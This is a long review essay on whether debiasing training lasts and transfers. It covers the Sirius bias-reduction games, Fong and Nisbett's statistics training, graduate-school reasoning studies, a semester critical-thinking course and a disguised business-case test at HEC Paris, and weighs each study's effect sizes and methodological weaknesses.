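A review follows each of the game's three episodes. In the first review, experts define the biases in two- or three-minute videos. Players then estimate how biased they were compared with the average player, which measures their bias blind spot. After that, they learn how they did, what evidence they missed and how they could avoid the error, for example by considering other explanations.

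The review also includes a real example of the same error, such as the search for weapons in Iraq. The designers included these examples because people often fail to apply a strategy to a new situation, and seeing it in several settings can help them recognise where else it applies. Players then answer practice questions on confirmation bias, with immediate feedback, before starting the next episode.

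During the first episode, players don't know the game is about bias, so their choices show how they normally behave. From the second episode on, they know what to look out for, so the researchers needed a separate test to find out whether the game had a wider effect.

### Two and three months later

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments run in Pittsburgh. The first used the game about Terry Hughes, and the second used a sequel about the other three biases, *Missing: The Final Secret*. *The Use of Theory in Designing a Serious Game* (Barton, Symborski and colleagues, 2016) describes the sequel's design. In each experiment, about two-thirds of the participants played the game for roughly an hour, and the rest watched a 30-minute video about the same biases. The video covered the first two of Fischhoff's four levels and suggested strategies, while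 the game covered all four levels.

Participants took a questionnaire before the training and another immediately afterwards. They took a third online, eight weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second. Scores ran from 0 (no biased answers) to 100 (all answers biased). In the first experiment, 196 of the 243 people who completed the laboratory session also completed the final test. In the second, 192 of 238 did.

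The table shows the improvement since the first questionnaire as an effect size.

| Bias | Game, same day | Game, at follow-up | Video, same day | Video, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment, follow-up after 8 weeks* | | | | |
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
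| *Second experiment, follow-up after 12 weeks* | | | | |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

Overall, the first game reduced bias by 46% on the day and 35% after eight weeks, and the second by 32% on the day and 24% after 12 weeks. Both games kept about three-quarters of their effect. The first video reduced bias by 19% on the day and 20% at follow-up, and the second by 26% on the day and 19% at follow-up.

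These apparently enormous effect sizes are not comparable with those from studies that compare a trained group with an untrained one. Where Morewedge and colleagues report enough detail to check, the effect size is the average change divided by the spread of people's individual changes, as in Burič's study.

The experiments also had no untrained group, so the only randomised comparison is between the game and the video. Judging by the reported statistics, the first game's advantage over the video was about 1.1 standard deviations on the day and 0.5 after eight weeks, adjusting for starting scores. The second game's advantage fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 at 12 weeks, when it was not quite significant (p = 0.057). The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of playing a game, because the games took twice as long as the videos and also taught some rules of logic and statistics.

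Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much people would have improved just by taking the questionnaire three times. They used a different version each time, but people could still have become familiar with the types of question.

The first questionnaire covered six forms of confirmation bias, but the game taught only three. On the day, players improved about equally on the taught forms (0.78) and the untaught ones (0.79). Eight weeks later, the improvements were 0.24 on the taught forms and 0.65 on the untaught ones. That gap may only reflect different starting scores, since it was not significant once the researchers allowed for them. Either way, players showed no visible advantage on the forms they had been taught. Morewedge and colleagues conclude that the training generalised, but practice with the questionnaire could also explain part of the gain on the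 untaught forms.

### An independent comparison

IARPA also paid for outside testing. In *The Assessment of Biases in Cognition*, the research organisation MITRE describes a standard test it built for Sirius with the Educational Testing Service. Symborski and colleagues report a trial in which evaluators from MITRE and Johns Hopkins University used a test of this kind to compare the game about Terry Hughes with a video.

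The trial included 112 students and 59 working intelligence analysts. The game reduced errors by 25% among students and 27% among analysts. Among the 38 students who played the game and took the follow-up test, the improvement was 29% on the day and 28% eight weeks later. They had improved slightly more on the day than all the students who played, which suggests that they were not quite typical. Only 11 of the analysts who played the game took the follow-up test. Their improvement fell from 27% to 20%, but the group is too small to show much about how well the training lasts among professionals.

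*Teaching Decision Making With Serious Games* (Rhodes, Kopecky and colleagues, 2017) then compared games by different teams. According to the review by Korteling and colleagues, the first experiment had 301 participants in seven groups. Five groups each played a different game, one watched a video about the biases and one watched an unrelated video. All five games and the video about the biases reduced bias immediately, and three of the games reduced it more than that video did. Eight weeks later, four of the games did better than the video about the biases.

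The second experiment retested the three games that had outperformed the video on the day of training. Two of them did so again, but none outperformed it after 12 weeks. The games may still have had an effect by then, because the video was also a form of training. But if a half-hour video works as well after three months, an agency has little reason to pay for a game.

The untrained group, which watched the unrelated video, was less biased eight weeks later than immediately after the video. Taking the test apparently reduced their bias a little. The games reduced bias by more, so practice on the test can't explain all of the improvement that Morewedge and colleagues found, though it probably explains some.

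The video taught people the definitions of the biases better than the games did, but the games generally reduced bias more. Morewedge and colleagues found the same pattern on the day of training. In their first experiment, people who watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on recognising and telling apart the biases, and those who played the game scored 59. Eight weeks later both groups scored about 50, up from 35 before the training. By then, players had lost nearly half of their gain in knowledge but only a quarter of their reduction in bias, so people evidently don't need to remember what a bias is called to avoid it on a questionnaire.

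### Playing twice

Repeating a session might make its effects last longer, but Korteling and colleagues review experiments with conflicting results. Elena Bessarabova and colleagues ran three experiments, with nearly 2,000 participants in total, on a game called MACBETH. In the first two, playing twice reduced the bias blind spot more than playing once when participants were tested the same day, but the difference had disappeared eight weeks later. Benjamin Clegg and colleagues found that playing another game a second time, 10 or 12 days after the first, made no difference that day but did help after 12 weeks.

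Combining methods may also help. Yu-Hao Lee and colleagues taught people about anchoring and representativeness with a slideshow, a game or both. After four weeks, the benefits had shrunk significantly for people who got only the slideshow or only the game, but not for people who got both. Those who got both also spent more time on the subject, so a longer slideshow might have worked as well.

Results also vary between experiments. Clegg and colleagues reduced the bias blind spot with a game in 2014, but when Adrienne Shaw and colleagues repeated the work with another version of the game, neither that version nor the video reduced the bias.

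### A three-hour class

The Sirius games did not cover errors such as the sunk-cost effect or framing. Aczel, Bago and colleagues tested training against ten biases, including these two, on 154 Hungarian university students (*Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, 2015). Students in two groups attended a single three-hour class, and a third group received no training.

The class used two methods. In awareness training, a teacher explained a bias, gave a real-life example and suggested how to avoid it. In analogical training, students working in twos or threes read stories that differed on the surface but contained the same error, and had to work out what the stories had in common. After the teacher explained the bias, they recalled or imagined occasions when they might make the error themselves and planned what they would do. One group had analogical training for six of the biases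 and awareness training for the other four, and the second group had the reverse.

Four weeks later, the trained students had improved only on a combined score for four statistical errors, such as ignoring base rates or sample size. Students who had analogical training for these errors did significantly better than untrained students (p = 0.007). Those who had awareness training did not (p = 0.14), but the two methods did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers found no lasting improvement on anchoring, framing, overconfidence, sunk costs or outcome bias (the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out).

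Students who had analogical training got better at taking sample size into account, although Korteling and colleagues write that none of the individual biases improved. Students had the most room to improve on this question, since only 16% had answered it correctly before the training, compared with 64% for anchoring.

The test had only one question for each bias, so it could easily have missed modest improvements. It could also have shown an improvement by chance. Aczel and colleagues made six main comparisons, one for the combined score and five for single biases. If the training had done nothing, there would still be about an 11% chance of at least one comparison having a p-value of 0.02 or lower, the level the combined score reached.

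If the result is real, the class may have taught the students statistical rules they lacked. Aczel and colleagues suggest that people make statistical errors because they don't know the rules, whereas avoiding other biases depends more on suppressing a tempting answer. In that case, the students could have improved without becoming any more inclined to stop and think.

In *Cognitive debiasing in college environment*, Makay tested both kinds of error, using the conjunction fallacy as an example of failing to override a tempting answer and base-rate neglect as an example of missing mindware. In contrast to the previous result, a single 40-minute class reduced both errors, on the same day and eight weeks later.

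### National risk analysts

Most of these participants were students or other young adults, who might have more to learn than professionals. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested more than half of the people who assess national risks such as floods, pandemics and terrorism for one European country. The analysts had gathered for a conference, and 56 of them completed both questionnaires, as did 116 master's students in related subjects.

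The training took about 40 minutes. Participants heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and then worked together on a business case modelled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The questionnaires, which covered both national risks and other subjects, tested whether participants looked for evidence that could prove a hypothesis wrong.

Confirmation bias fell by a similar amount among analysts and students. The effect is about 0.35 when calculated in the same way as Morewedge and colleagues' figures, close to the 0.38 for their video on the day of training. After the training, analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions, and students to more than 45%.

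Before the training, the analysts were less biased than the students, even on questions unrelated to their work. Heerma van Voss and colleagues had not expected this, because expertise in one field often doesn't carry over to others. Weather forecasters, for example, are good at judging the chance of rain but overconfident about general knowledge. Age, education and prior knowledge of biases did not explain the analysts' advantage. Years of assessing risks may have improved their thinking generally, or governments may choose people who already think carefully.

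This experiment shows that a short session can help experienced professionals, but not how long the benefit lasts, because participants took the second questionnaire on the same day. It also had no untrained group.

It also casts doubt on what a smaller bias blind spot means. People whose blind spot shrank were no more likely than others to show less confirmation bias. Someone who has just heard that everybody underestimates their own bias can easily rate themselves as no better than average, which is enough for a perfect score on the bias blind spot. The bias blind spot showed the most lasting improvement of the three biases in Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment, but admitting to bias seems to be separate from avoiding it.

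### Changes that disappeared within days

Lasting effects on questionnaires are more impressive given that many immediate effects in research on racial attitudes turned out to be very brief. Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, tested nine ways to change people's scores on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can. In one round, they press one key for White faces and good words, and another for Black faces and bad words. Another round reverses the pairings. People who are faster with the first pairings score as having an implicit preference for White people.

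In one intervention, participants imagined that a White man assaulted them and a Black man rescued them. In another, they practised pairing Black faces with good words and White faces with bad ones, using famous examples such as Oprah Winfrey and Adolf Hitler. Other interventions gave people strategies for overcoming bias.

The two studies had 6,321 participants in total. All nine interventions, including a sham, reduced implicit preferences immediately. None had any effect when participants retook the test several hours to several days later. The first study was too small to rule out a modest lasting effect, but the second had 5,295 participants from 17 American universities.

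At least one of the immediate effects may have depended on a reminder. The experimenters told people who had read the story about the assault to keep it in mind during the immediate test, but did not remind them days later. A prompt to consider the opposite similarly helps people while they are following it.

Training can sometimes change a fast response for longer. People who had the five-minute lesson on base rates were still giving better fast answers two months later. This may be partly because the lesson explained why the first answer was wrong, while several of Lai and colleagues' interventions only exposed people to new examples. But the effects of the interventions that taught strategies did not last either, and the two kinds of test have little in common.

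An immediate test therefore could not have shown which of the nine interventions would last. Lai and colleagues cite an analysis of 585 experiments on changing implicit associations, of which only 22 tested people again after the first session. Nine of the 22 found lasting change, seven found none and six had mixed results.

### Whether people learn a trick

Delayed tests of debiasing are also rare. Korteling and colleagues found 52 potentially relevant studies, but only 12 papers, describing 17 experiments, met their standards. All 17 experiments tested people at least two weeks after the training. The reviewers also looked for far transfer, but counted it only if researchers observed people's behaviour in a realistic setting outside the training, without telling them that it was a test. Only one paper met this requirement, by hiding the test of a Sirius game in a business case.

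Korteling and colleagues conclude that people may often have learned a "trick" without changing their underlying way of thinking. For example, the first Sirius game taught players to test a suspected cause by changing it and keeping everything else the same. A gardener who suspects that a new fertiliser is killing her plants should change the fertiliser but not the water or light. A player who remembers this rule can answer many questions about confirmation bias, but may still read only the newspapers she agrees with and forget facts that reflect badly on her party.

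This conclusion rests mostly on a lack of evidence. Eleven of the 12 papers did not test for far transfer as the reviewers define it, so they cannot show that it failed to occur. Korteling and colleagues also call the one positive result marginal because they say it involved only about 19% of participants. But earlier in the same review, they report that trained people were 19% less likely than untrained people to choose the inferior solution, which doesn't measure how many people the training helped.

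A trick can also be worth learning. The gardener's rule is mindware, and it will save her plants if she thinks of it at the right moment. The questionnaires could not show whether she would. For the follow-up test, Morewedge and colleagues sent a personal link to the people they had trained to avoid bias, and the test covered the same biases. That was a strong hint to be careful, and participants had a week to choose a convenient time to take the test.

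Trained people may also have scored better by overcorrecting. If a test of the fundamental attribution error only counts how often people blame someone's character, a person can get a perfect score by always blaming the situation. They would decide that Stephanie was having a bad day even if she had dodged every question for years. The two-response experiments avoided this flaw by including ordinary problems on which the obvious answer was right.

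For anchoring, it isn't even clear what the questionnaire measured. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of a questionnaire's consistency, approaches 1 when people who do well on one question also tend to do well on the others. It was between 0.52 and 0.62 for Morewedge and colleagues' anchoring questions, and Korteling and colleagues dismiss the anchoring results as meaningless. That may be too harsh, because random noise usually hides an improvement rather than creating one. People probably did get better at those particular questions. But if people who resist one anchor are not much more likely to resist the next, that improvement is weak evidence that they would resist a new one, such as the asking price of a house.

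These experiments show that an hour or less of training can change how people answer questionnaires that resemble the training, and that the change can last two or three months. Almost all of the evidence comes from a single research programme, which covered six biases. Korteling and colleagues suspect that other researchers may have tested other methods, found nothing and never published. None of the 17 experiments followed people for longer than 12 weeks, and the reviewers ask for studies that last at least a year.

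## University courses and the transfer of reasoning rules

A university course lasts far longer than a one-hour game, so a teacher can take students through dozens of examples of the same rule. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether students use such rules outside the classroom.

### An argument about Latin

European schools long taught Latin, mathematics and logic partly because people believed these subjects trained the mind in general. Plato thought that even slow learners became quicker after studying arithmetic. This theory is known as formal discipline, and in 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published experiments that helped discredit it.

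In an experiment by Thorndike and Woodworth, people estimated the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They became more accurate, but they usually improved less at estimating the areas of other shapes. The benefit of practice was uneven even between similar sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and only 3.1 for an area of 42. In four of the six sets of estimates examined, jumps like this were too common to be chance. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task probably helps with another only if the two share identical elements. On a strict reading, this implies that a statistics course would prepare students for little besides statistics exams.

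But the shared element could be an idea. Thorndike and Woodworth mention a participant who discovered a tendency to err in one direction and got into the habit of correcting for it, which also helped with the other shapes. If a habit that general can be an identical element, so can a statistical rule, which applies to both slot machines and restaurants. The question is then whether people can learn such general rules and remember to use them.

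### Gumballs and slot machines

The psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues reopened the dispute in the 1980s. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that a larger random sample is likely to resemble its population more closely.

The first experiment had 347 participants, who were adults and high school students from suburban New Jersey. One group read an explanation of the rule and watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn that was 70% blue and 30% red. Another group read three worked examples on subjects such as sport. A third group did both. For comparison, a fourth group read only a one-sentence definition with a brief example, and a fifth received no training.

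Everyone then wrote answers to 18 everyday problems, and the law of large numbers applied to 15 of them. In one of these 15, a traveller plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. A good answer points out that the traveller has seen only a handful of results.

Untrained people used some kind of statistical reasoning in 42% of their answers to the 15 problems, and people who had read the definition did so in 44%. The figure was 56% after the explanation, 54% after the examples and 64% after both. The share of statistical answers that applied the idea correctly also rose, from 54% without training to 71% after both the explanation and the examples.

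The examples all concerned measurable things, such as sports results, but they helped just as much with problems about lotteries or choosing a college from personal impressions. In a second experiment, with 166 Michigan undergraduates, Fong and colleagues varied the subject of the examples. The training again helped no more with problems on the same subject as the examples than with other problems.

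Fong and colleagues tested a much easier kind of transfer than Boissin and colleagues did, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Fong and colleagues tested whether people can use the same rule on a new subject. In the experiments by Boissin and colleagues, people who had learned about conjunctions did no better a few minutes later on base-rate problems, which need a different rule.

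The researchers also checked whether people had simply learned to complain about small samples, by including problems with large samples, where that complaint would be wrong. Training made no real difference on four of the seven opportunities to make this mistake. On the other three, trained people made it about 16% of the time, compared with about 10% for untrained people.

However, the test came straight after the training, and the trained groups were told that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems, so they did not have to work out for themselves which rule to use. The definition alone had almost no effect, so a reminder was not enough to improve people's answers.

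A later master's thesis tested training on a different rule. Truong (2022) used Venn diagrams to teach people about conjunctions, then gave them the Linda problem, a much-studied test of the conjunction fallacy. The lesson still helped when Truong tried to hide its connection to the test.

### A telephone survey about sport

In their last experiment, Fong and colleagues tested students at home. They randomly selected men from the class list of an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan and telephoned them in either the first or the last week of term. The interviewer said she was conducting a campus survey of opinions on sport, and began with genuine questions about current controversies. None of the 193 students voiced suspicion.

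She then asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. Many students said that success makes players lazy. A statistical answer is that players have good and bad years, and the award goes to someone who has just had an exceptionally good one. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The share of students who gave a statistical answer rose from 16% at the start of term to 37% at the end. On a question about why early-season batting averages are higher than any player can sustain, it rose from 50% to 70%. The course had no effect on answers to two other questions, one about tie-breaks in squash and one about whether marriage harms athletes' performance.

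This is good evidence of far transfer, because the students used what they had learned in a different setting without any reminder. But many of their answers were vague remarks about luck, and most students finished a term of statistics without giving a good statistical answer to either question. On the rookie question, only 38% of the statistical answers at the end of term were good, so about 14% of all students gave a good answer, up from about 2%. On the batting question, the share rose from 12% to 35%.

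Over time, people also come to use a rule in a narrower range of subjects. In an experiment reported in 1991, Fong and Nisbett taught students the law of large numbers through examples from one subject, then tested them on the same subject or a different one. Students tested immediately did equally well on either subject. After two weeks, students did as well as before on the subject they had practised but worse on the other, where they still did better than untrained students.

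These students could still use the rule on the familiar subject, so they had not forgotten it. They seem to have become less likely to notice that it applied to other subjects. A test on the day of a lesson can therefore make learning look more general than it will be two weeks later.

### Two years of graduate school

Graduate students use the rules of their field every day for years. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested new graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan and retested 206 of them two years later.

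In one question, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by saying that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office. Students had to choose the fact that would most weaken this defence. The correct answer was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two most comparable cities nearby. Another question used the old argument that Latin is worth studying because pupils who take it score higher on verbal tests. Those pupils may have been more able to begin with.

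On questions about statistics and research methods, the psychology students improved dramatically and the medical students substantially, while the law and chemistry students did not improve significantly. All four groups made only small gains in general verbal reasoning, so the psychology and medical students had not simply become better at taking tests. In a separate check, 129 medical students took the test twice about six weeks apart, and practice alone did not raise their scores.

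Law students improved at checking whether people had followed a conditional rule. One question asked which passengers' forms an airport official must turn over to make sure that everyone entering the country has had a cholera vaccination. The official must turn over the forms of people who are entering and the forms that list no cholera vaccination. Lawyers get plenty of practice with permissions and obligations like this. Medical and psychology students also improved on these questions, but chemistry students did not.

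Lehman and colleagues argue that students learn the reasoning their field requires. Medical students hear constantly about unreliable tests and about habits that go together, such as smoking and drinking coffee. Chemistry students mostly study reactions with definite causes, so they have little need for control groups.

A smaller comparison in Los Angeles suggests that learning the rules formally may not be enough. Among psychology students in social fields, third-years scored 64% on the questions about statistics and methods, and first-years scored 41%. Among those in fields closer to natural science, third-years scored 36% and first-years 47%, a difference that was not significant. Both groups learn the formal rules, but Lehman and colleagues think students in social fields get far more practice applying them to everyday events. The groups were tiny, with as few as eight students, and the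 researchers split the students by field only after noticing that the overall gains were smaller than in Michigan.

Students also choose their own fields, so those who chose psychology might have improved at statistical and methodological reasoning anyway. The Michigan students who took both tests had similar scores on this reasoning across fields when they arrived, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

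These findings do not support the old case for formal discipline. Patricia Cheng, Nisbett and others found that even a whole course in logic did not help students with problems about conditional rules, but a brief lesson on obligations did. Lehman and colleagues suggest that the rules worth teaching are those people have already partly worked out from daily life.

### A semester of critical thinking

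Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, report much larger effects from a course built on a similar idea. The course, in the philosophy department of an American state university, introduced each of five rules with a case so easy that most students applied the rule without help:

- **Causation.** A correlation alone does not show that one thing causes another. Someone eats a chocolate bar, has acne the next day and blames the chocolate.
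- **Regression.** Extreme events tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. For a similar reason, very tall teenagers tend to have shorter best friends.
- **Sunk costs.** Past costs are not a reason to continue. A young person stays in a failing relationship because of the effort already invested in it.
- **Opportunity costs.** An option is worth choosing only if there is no better alternative. Someone who may keep one of three envelopes finds $5 in the first and takes it without looking in the others.
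- **The gambler's fallacy.** Independent events do not compensate for earlier ones. A fair coin that has come up heads several times is no more likely to come up tails next.

Students discussed an easy case, usually worked out the rule themselves and publicly agreed with it. They also learned a slogan for each rule, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses."

The students spent the rest of the semester practising on harder cases, with problems for different rules mixed together. A student who sees the flaw in the chocolate argument may still judge capital punishment by her politics and an exercise programme by how well it worked for her. When students failed to apply a rule, the teacher reminded them of the easy case for that rule, for example by asking whether the problem was like the one with the envelopes. They then had to admit they had broken a rule they had already accepted.

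Bishop and colleagues compared 113 students in this course with 284 in other introductory philosophy courses that did not teach the rules. At the start and end of the semester, students read one short argument for each rule and rated how much reason it gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). One argument was that crime in Moldova fell by 3% in the two years after the country passed an anti-crime law, so the law reduced crime. All five arguments were weak or worthless, so lower ratings were better.

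| Rule | Critical thinking students, start → end | Other students, start → end | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 5.37 → 1.41 | 5.53 → 5.55 | 2.01 |
| Regression | 4.52 → 2.04 | 4.74 → 4.96 | 1.42 |
| Opportunity costs | 5.38 → 2.24 | 5.38 → 5.65 | 1.35 |
| Causation | 4.34 → 2.73 | 4.54 → 4.65 | 0.91 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 2.19 → 2.15 | 2.30 → 2.66 | 0.18 |

The effects on the first four rules are very large. Dividing the gap between the two groups' final ratings by the ordinary spread of ratings would give even larger effects, between about 1.3 and 2.8. Students had little room to improve on the gambler's fallacy because most rejected that argument from the start.

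### Sixteen months later

Bishop and colleagues invited everyone to take another test, with new arguments, 16 months after the course. Only 94 people took it, 28 from the critical thinking course and 66 from the others. The table shows their average ratings on all three tests. The last column is the gap between the groups at 16 months, divided by the ordinary spread of ratings.

| Rule | Critical thinking students: start, end, 16 months | Other students: start, end, 16 months | Published d | Gap at 16 months |
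|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 4.79, 1.54, 1.86 | 5.59, 5.38, 4.17 | 1.00 | 1.3 |
| Opportunity costs | 5.50, 2.39, 2.32 | 5.29, 5.45, 4.95 | 1.06 | 1.5 |
| Causation | 4.54, 2.32, 3.39 | 4.32, 4.26, 4.98 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| Regression | 4.75, 2.04, 3.18 | 4.75, 4.86, 4.25 | 0.96 | 0.6 |

The published figures come from an analysis of all three tests together, so they partly reflect the large differences at the end of the course. The effect after 16 months, calculated directly, is larger than the published figure for three of the rules but smaller for regression.

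The trained students had kept almost all of their improvement on sunk costs and opportunity costs but had partly relapsed on causation and regression. After the course, their average rating of how convincing they found the causation argument rose by about one point. The untrained students' rating rose by 0.7 points over the same period, so much of the apparent relapse may be due to a more persuasive argument on the last test. The relapse on regression is clearer, because trained students found the new argument more convincing than the old one, while untrained students found it less convincing.

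Some of the remaining effect may have been general scepticism. To test for this, Bishop and colleagues included two arguments that gave good reason to accept their conclusions. One was the Moldovan argument with the added fact that crime had fallen by only 1% in similar countries without the law. At the end of the course, the trained students rated this version at 3.97 and the version without the comparison at 2.73, so they were responding to the missing evidence. The other students rated the version with the comparison slightly lower than the one without it.

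After 16 months, however, the trained students rated the two good arguments 0.5 and 0.7 points lower than the other students. Part of the larger difference existed before the course. A general reluctance to accept arguments could still explain a good part of the remaining 1.1-point gap on regression, but not the gaps of more than two points on sunk costs and opportunity costs.

The students chose their courses, so the two groups may have differed from the start in ways that the first test did not measure. Such differences could hardly explain why one group's ratings fell by two or three points while the other's stayed the same, although students who choose critical thinking may be especially willing to learn it. Each rule was tested with only one question, so the results also depend heavily on how well each question worked. An earlier study by the same team, which did not check for scepticism,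 compared 147 trained students with 248 others. The trained students improved on the same four rules, and the improvement was still present in a test with new questions 19 weeks after the course.

A more serious problem is that every test had the same format, and the invitation came from a team that included the students' former teacher. This gave people a strong hint about what to look for, as in the follow-up tests of the *Missing* games. The sunk-cost question on the last test was whether a country's past losses in a war were a reason to go on fighting. A former student could recognise the sunk-cost problem and answer "no reason", yet still sit through a bad film because the ticket was expensive.

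### Why one course did so much better than average

Randomised trials of debiasing in education have had much less impressive results. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found 54 trials with 10,941 participants. The average effect across 41 of them was 0.26 standard deviations, so the average trained student did better than about 60% of untrained ones. All the studies had an unclear or high risk of bias, and there were some signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the true average may be lower.

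Length can't be the only reason the critical thinking course had larger effects. Bishop and colleagues cite an introductory psychology class that spent a semester on scientific literacy and improved students' ability to tell causal statements from correlational ones by 0.60. They estimate that the statistics course in the telephone survey increased statistical answers by 0.48 and 0.42 on the two questions where it helped.

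The teaching method probably also mattered. *Change my mind* (2025), the University of Queensland's account of the review its researchers led, reports that practice with feedback worked better than lessons that only explained what a bias is. The critical thinking students had months of both.

Bishop and colleagues also picked rules that suited this kind of teaching. All five are simple, and each forbids a particular kind of inference, so a student who spots the pattern knows the answer. Swaryandini and colleagues found that some biases, such as judging probability by resemblance, were hard to reduce, and an average over many biases includes these harder cases.

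The test also matched the lessons closely. The average effect on the four rules that improved was 1.4 at the end of the course. If the test had covered 20 biases and students had not improved on the other 16, the average would have been 0.28, even though the course would have taught them exactly as much. An effect size can therefore depend heavily on what researchers choose to measure, though this doesn't show that the trials in the review used broader tests.

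The review included only randomised trials, so this course would not have qualified. Random assignment might well reduce its effects, though probably not to 0.26. The two results are compatible if most debiasing lessons do little and a long course can greatly improve students' use of a few well-chosen rules.

### Seeing that a rule applies

Many of these experiments suggest that people often know a rule but fail to notice when they need it. In the first experiment by Fong and colleagues, 75% of answers used statistical reasoning when a problem involved obvious chance, such as a lottery, compared with 48% for problems about subjects such as sports results and 33% for problems about personal impressions. The subject mainly affected whether people thought to use statistics, because when they did, they used it about equally well on all three kinds of problem.

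In another of their experiments, undergraduates explained why a businesswoman was usually disappointed when she returned to restaurants where her first meal had been excellent. Of those who had never taken statistics, only 5% gave a statistical explanation, such as that she had been lucky the first time. The rest gave other reasons, such as that the chef had left or that her expectations were too high. In a second version, a man in Japan cannot read the menu and orders by dropping a pencil on it, and 50% gave a statistical explanation. The pencil made them think about chance without teaching them any statistics.

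According to Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, people are more likely to use statistical rules when they can easily see what the sample is and how chance affects the result, or when their culture treats the subject as a matter of statistics. For example, most people know that a few rolls of a die prove little, but few think of a job interview as a small sample of someone's behaviour.

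Recognizing that a rule applies isn't enough if people understand it only vaguely. Among undergraduates who had not taken statistics, only about 10% of the statistical explanations for the disappointing meals were good, and the pencil did not improve their quality. The figure was nearly 80% among scientists at a research laboratory, most of whom had doctorates and had taken many statistics courses.

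Recognising that a rule applies is also different from doubting one's first answer. Someone who explains a disappointing return to an excellent restaurant by assuming the chef has left may feel no conflict, because the explanation is reasonable. Telling them to think harder might only produce more theories about the chef. They need to learn to consider luck when a return to something excellent is disappointing.

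A course that teaches such cues could change the part of a person's deliberation policy that determines what to think about. This would take much less effort than doubting everything, because a student who has learned to ask for a comparison whenever a politician takes credit for falling crime has to do extra thinking only when someone makes that kind of claim.

Bishop and colleagues favour this explanation of their results, but they could not isolate it. Every group that learned the rules also spent months practising spotting them, and the slogans, the grades and the public commitment may all have helped. Their tests also asked students to evaluate each argument, a prompt that viewers don't usually get when a politician speaks on television.

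## Tests at work in business, forecasting and medicine

Daniel Kahneman raised a basic objection to debiasing training. People may correct a bias when something reminds them of it, as a test usually does, but decisions at work and at home rarely come with a reminder.

### Kahneman's objection

The journalist Ben Yagoda wanted to train himself out of his own biases. In *The Cognitive Biases Tricking Your Brain*, a 2018 Atlantic article, he writes that Kahneman told him biases resemble the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal after someone has measured them, so the person can only learn to distrust what they see. That is easy with a familiar drawing and much harder in the middle of an argument.

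Kahneman told Yagoda that nobody can improve intuition. The short lessons that improved people's fast answers in the laboratory are evidence against this, at least for narrow types of problem. He also said that very long training might lead people to reason when they get a cue, but that "the world doesn't provide cues". Laboratory results can't easily refute this claim, because a test is itself a cue. But in Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise*, Kahneman said he thought people could talk themselves out of some biases.

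Richard Nisbett, whose team ran the telephone survey about sport, was more optimistic. He told Yagoda that people who do better on a test will do better in the real world. He thought Kahneman and Tversky had chosen hard problems that lead almost everyone to the wrong answer, whereas he had studied easier ones where teaching has large effects. He also said that economists, who learn about sunk costs, routinely walk out of bad films, although people who think that way might be drawn to economics in the first place.

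Yagoda took Nisbett's online course and then a test that Nisbett gives to Michigan students. Nisbett guessed that very few final-year students would have done as well. But Yagoda had not taken the test before the course, and he knew why he was answering the questions, so his score couldn't settle the disagreement. Settling it would require a test that people don't recognise as one.

### A racing team with a fragile engine

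Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) describe a test of this kind at HEC Paris, a business school, in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. The school offered 318 graduate students a free session with the game about Terry Hughes, the missing neighbour, and all but two signed up. Students chose from sessions held over 20 days and played for 80 to 100 minutes.

The students also had to solve a business case in one of their regular classes. The syllabus did not mention the case, different staff ran it, and nobody connected it with the game. Some students had already played the game by then, and the rest served as the untrained group.

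In the case, each student led a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing meant a certain loss, while racing looked profitable as long as the engine was unlikely to fail. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, with no obvious pattern. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, showed the temperatures in races without a failure. Only students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail at that day's low temperature.

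Like the exercise for the national risk analysts, the case is modelled on the Challenger launch, on a cold morning in 1986. Before the launch, engineers looked at flights with damaged seals but neglected those without damage, nearly all of which had been in warm weather.

Sellier and colleagues analysed the 290 students who were certain they did not know the case. Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, the worse option, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students (p = 0.022).

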